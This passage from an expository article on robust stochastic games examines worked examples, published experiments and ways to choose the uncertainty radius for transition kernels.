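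In the worked example, if nature moves 0.3 of the probability instead of the 0.2 that the max-player planned for, the bound guarantees that always playing $a_2$ still earns at least 0.30. The actual worst case is 0.35, because all of the extra probability moves from a draw to a loss, which is worth only half a point less, while the bound allows for a drop of a whole point.

### The price in the worked example

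The security policy for a radius of 0.2 always plays $a_2$. Its value is 0.06 lower than the nominal policy's in the nominal game and 0.04 higher in the worst case.

Smaller radii give policies in between. For $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.2, the robust stage game has no saddle point until the very end of the range, and the 2×2 formula gives

$$P(a_1)=\frac{0.1-0.5\,\sigma}{0.5-0.5\,\sigma}.$$

| Radius used to compute the policy | $P(a_1)$ | Guarantee at that radius | Guarantee under the nominal kernel | Guarantee at radius 0.2 |
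|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.360 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.518 | 0.547 | 0.368 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.478 | 0.533 | 0.378 |
| 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.438 | 0.518 | 0.388 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

Whether a robust policy is worth using depends on how likely a bad kernel is. If nature can move an amount $r \le 0.2$, the nominal policy guarantees $0.56-r$ and always playing $a_2$ guarantees $0.5-0.5r$, so $a_2$ is better only when $r$ exceeds 0.12. If instead the kernel is either the nominal one or the worst one within 0.2, and the min-player knows which, the max-player does better on average with $a_2$ only if the bad case has a probability above 60%. The threshold for the min-player is 20%, because its cautious mixture does 0.02 worse under the nominal kernel and 0.08 better in the worst case.

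How much the security policy gives up also depends on the opponent. If the min-player keeps to its nominal mixture, which plays $b_1$ 40% of the time, the max-player earns 0.56 under the nominal kernel with either action. The security policy earns 0.06 less only if the min-player notices that the max-player always plays $a_2$ and responds with $b_1$.

### A near-tie in the fishing game

In the fishing game of Shi and colleagues, a robust solution removes the effect of a tiny model error. Fishing legally costs the fisherman 1 per step. Fishing illegally costs 20 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, for an average of $20p$, which is less than 1 when $p$ is below 0.05. At $p=0.049$ he fishes illegally and the officer patrols, while at $p=0.051$ he fishes legally and the officer does not patrol.

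In the robust version, each player allows $p$ to deviate by 0.005. The fisherman then plans for an average cost of 1.08 from illegal fishing in the first city and 1.12 in the second, so he fishes legally in both.

This example illustrates sensitivity more than it provides evidence for robust policies. The fisherman's cost differs little between the two choices, 0.98 against 1 per step, because losing the licence has no effect on later rewards in the model. The officer's reward changes much more, from 1 per step to about 2.9, which is possible only because the game is not zero-sum. The robust solution also has a threshold, at a nominal $p$ of 0.045, so cities at 0.044 and 0.046 would again get opposite solutions. The error matters here through the rewards, not the transitions.

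### The queue with an unreliable server

Kardeş and colleagues used simulation to test their game between an internet service provider and a router. They first checked whether the nominal solution is sensitive to the service rates by drawing rates at random from the intervals and solving the game again. The provider's strategy came out markedly different each time.

They then fixed both players' strategies, either both nominal or both robust, and drew a new service rate uniformly from the interval at every visit to a state. They ran 300 simulations for each interval width. The value is what the router pays the provider, starting from an empty queue.

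| Width of the service-time interval | Mean, nominal | Mean, robust | Standard deviation, nominal | Standard deviation, robust | Runs in which the provider beat its worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,194 | 1,192 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 65% |
| 6 seconds | 1,196 | 1,196 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 83% |
| 10 seconds | 1,194 | 1,193 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 94% |
| 14 seconds | 1,194 | 1,193 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 99% |
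| 18 seconds | 1,192 | 1,192 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 99% |

The robust strategies hardly changed the average but reduced the standard deviation by 2% to 14%. With 300 runs, the ratio of two estimated standard deviations has a random error of about 6%, so the reductions at the two narrowest widths could easily be noise. The largest reduction is a little over two standard errors. The effect shrank again at 18 seconds, and the paper's explanation is that the players may have become too conservative.

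The simulation favors the nominal strategies because it draws a new service rate at every visit, so errors can cancel out. A server that ran slowly all day would be a harder test, and closer to what the robust strategies guard against. The simulation also doesn't show how a robust player fares against an opponent who exploits its caution, because both players always switched strategies together.

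### An early test with neural networks

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained neural-network policies in four simple simulated worlds. Their method extends MADDPG, a 2017 multi-agent learning algorithm, with a network that plays nature by choosing unfavourable rewards. They compared the two methods with increasing levels of random noise added to the rewards.

In the keep-away game, an agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary tries to stop it. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target when playing against an adversary trained with ordinary MADDPG.

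| Noise level | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 10.15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.21 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 5.35 |

The robust agent did much better than the ordinary agent with noise and much worse without it. Robustness may explain some of the loss without noise, but not all of it, because the robust agent spent twice as long on the target at noise level 1 as at level 0. Training a second network probably had side effects too. In a predator–prey game, robust prey were caught slightly less often than ordinary prey at every noise level, including zero, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

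These experiments tested uncertain rewards but kept the transition probabilities fixed, so they don't show how the policies would perform if those probabilities changed.

### Computed guarantees in large games

He and Parker used much larger case studies. They took existing benchmark games and let every transition probability other than 0 and 1 vary by a small amount in either direction. For the zero-sum games, which had up to 2.2 million states, solving the robust version took at most about twice as long as solving the nominal one. Sometimes it took less time, because wider intervals flatten the values and the iteration converges sooner.

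In one game, a radio user tries to get half of its messages through while a jammer interferes. An uncertainty of 0.01 in each probability lowered the success probability the user can guarantee from 0.84 to 0.80 with 6 time slots, and from 0.77 to 0.71 with 12. This loss grew with the length of the game, but much more slowly than the worst-case bound of $H(H-1)/2$ allows.

The benchmarks in which a player minimises a cost are harder to interpret. In the smallest robot-coordination game, the expected cost fell from 4.55 to 4.39 when uncertainty was added. An adversarial nature would raise the cost, so nature seems to have minimised it too, which helps the player.

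All these numbers come from solving the robust equations, not from running the policies in altered environments. They are enough to find how much value a player gives up for a guarantee before using a policy. He and Parker also compute an optimistic version in which a player controls the uncertainty. In a zero-sum game, the two versions together bound the value under every kernel in the set.

### A trade-off between return and equilibrium gap

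Zhou and Wei ran the most direct tests of policies under altered transitions. They compared their learning algorithm with the same algorithm without the robust term. For each learned pair of policies, they measured the worst-case return over a family of perturbed environments and the *gap*, an estimate of how much the players could gain by switching policies.

| Game | Worst-case return, baseline | Worst-case return, robust |
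|---|---|---|
| Linear-mixture game with 8 features, 10 seeds | 0.230 | 0.239 |
| Small attack–defence game | 0.822 | 0.660 |
| Small queue game | 2.008 | 1.080 |
| Support-shift game, original version | 0.4562 | 0.4561 |
| Support-shift game, redesigned version | 0.498 | 0.574 |

The largest proportional gain is in the redesigned support-shift game, where the perturbation penalizes an aggressive action. The baseline put most of its probability on that action at the first step, and the robust policies mostly switched to the safe one. But Zhou and Wei redesigned the game after the original version failed to separate the methods, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it matters.

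In the linear-mixture game, the robust method's improvement averaged 0.0094 across matched seeds (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0182). The robust method was slightly behind with 16 features and slightly ahead with 32, but both differences were well within the noise of five seeds.

The queue game shows why a small drop under perturbation is a poor measure of robustness. The robust pair's return fell only from 1.154 to 1.080, while the baseline's fell from 4.077 to 2.008, but the baseline still earned almost twice as much in the worst case. An exact security policy guarantees at least as much as the nominal policy over the uncertainty set it was computed for. But these policies were learned approximately, and each return also depends on the min-player that learned alongside, so a low return can mean a weak max-player or a strong opponent.

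The same ambiguity explains the trade-off between return and gap. The algorithm normally spends some episodes exploring what each player could gain by deviating. Without this exploration, the worst-case return in the linear-mixture game rose from 0.239 to 0.288, but the gap rose from 0.007 to 0.064. Switching off a validation threshold had almost the same effect. The extra return of 0.049 is smaller than the new gap, so it may reflect a min-player that had not learned to defend itself, and a better opponent could reduce the max-player's return.

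### Choosing the radius

If the only source of error is limited data, statistics can supply the radius. He and Parker note that probability intervals can come from confidence intervals, and a similar calculation works for TV sets. The TV distance between the observed frequencies and the true row is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of next states. With $m$ possible next states there are $2^m$ such sets. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each shows that, after $n$ observations, the distance is with probability $1-\eta$ at most

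$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln 2+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

With three possible next states and 95% confidence, 64 observations of a row give a radius of 0.20 and 1,000 observations give 0.05. With 1,000 possible next states, a radius of 0.20 takes about 8,700 observations. Dividing $\eta$ by the number of rows makes the guarantee cover all rows at once, and adds little to the radius because the number of rows enters through a logarithm. Each row can have its own radius without changing how the Bellman recursion works, so the players can be less cautious about well-observed transitions than about rare ones.

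This radius doesn't allow for changes in the environment since the data were collected. By the triangle inequality, a set centred on the estimate needs a radius equal to the sampling error plus the largest expected change. The change can be estimated by comparing data from different periods or places, but noise inflates the estimate. For example, two batches of 100 tosses of the same fair coin differ by a TV distance of 0.056 on average.

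The alternative is validation, which means solving the game for several radii and evaluating each policy in environments that played no part in the design, such as data from another month or a simulator with altered settings. Once the max-player's policy and the kernel are fixed, finding the opponent's best reply is an ordinary single-player decision problem, so in small games a solver can compute exactly what the policy guarantees under that kernel. The evaluation should let the opponent reply to each policy. In the worked example, if the min-player sticks to the nominal mixture, every policy looks equally good under the nominal kernel, which hides how much value the robust policies give up there.

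Which policy looks better can depend on the validation measure. In the linear-mixture game of Zhou and Wei, the learner's internal estimate of the worst-case return was higher for the baseline (0.230) than for the robust policy (0.204), but the exact worst-case return was higher for the robust policy. They chose one of their settings by looking at the exact return, which they acknowledge a learner could not do during training.

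A user who has no idea how large the model error is likely to be can start by deciding how much of the nominal guarantee to give up. In the worked example, giving up 0.03 allows $P(a_1)=0.1$, which corresponds to a radius of 0.11. Very large radii are not useful. At a TV radius of 1, nature controls every transition, so the policy maximises only the immediate reward.

### Objections and replies

Worst-case values are usually too pessimistic as forecasts. In the queueing simulation, the provider beat its worst-case profit in 99% of runs at the two widest intervals. But the robust value is a lower bound, and a low bound doesn't imply a poor policy. The robust strategies in that simulation earned the same on average as the nominal ones. In the worked example, the max-player is guaranteed 0.40 in the worst case and 0.50 if the nominal kernel is right. Pessimism is a bigger problem when caution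 changes the policy a lot and bad kernels are unlikely, as the 60% threshold shows. In that case, using a smaller radius or a set that rules out impossible transitions helps more than giving up robustness.

*The sets don't account for correlated errors.* A rectangular set lets nature choose the worst row everywhere, even when one unknown, such as the wind in the drone example, governs all of them. The guarantee remains valid because the true kernel is still in the larger set, but the value is too low and the policy may be too cautious. Factor models capture some of these links without making the computation harder. For other links, a user can solve the rectangular game, fix the resulting policy, and evaluate it for each plausible value of the shared unknown. This gives a more realistic guarantee for that policy but won't find the best policy for the linked problem.

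Most of the tests that ran policies in altered environments were small. The tests by Zhou and Wei each took under two minutes on an ordinary processor and used no neural networks. The experiment with RTZ-VI-LCB measured only how quickly the error shrinks with more data. The guarantee is a theorem and needs no experiment, and the benchmarks of He and Parker show that exact solutions are feasible with millions of states. Experiments are still needed to determine whether real transition errors stay within a radius that leaves a useful guarantee, and whether approximate learners preserve enough of that guarantee. The second is in doubt because the robust learner had the lower worst-case return in two small games.
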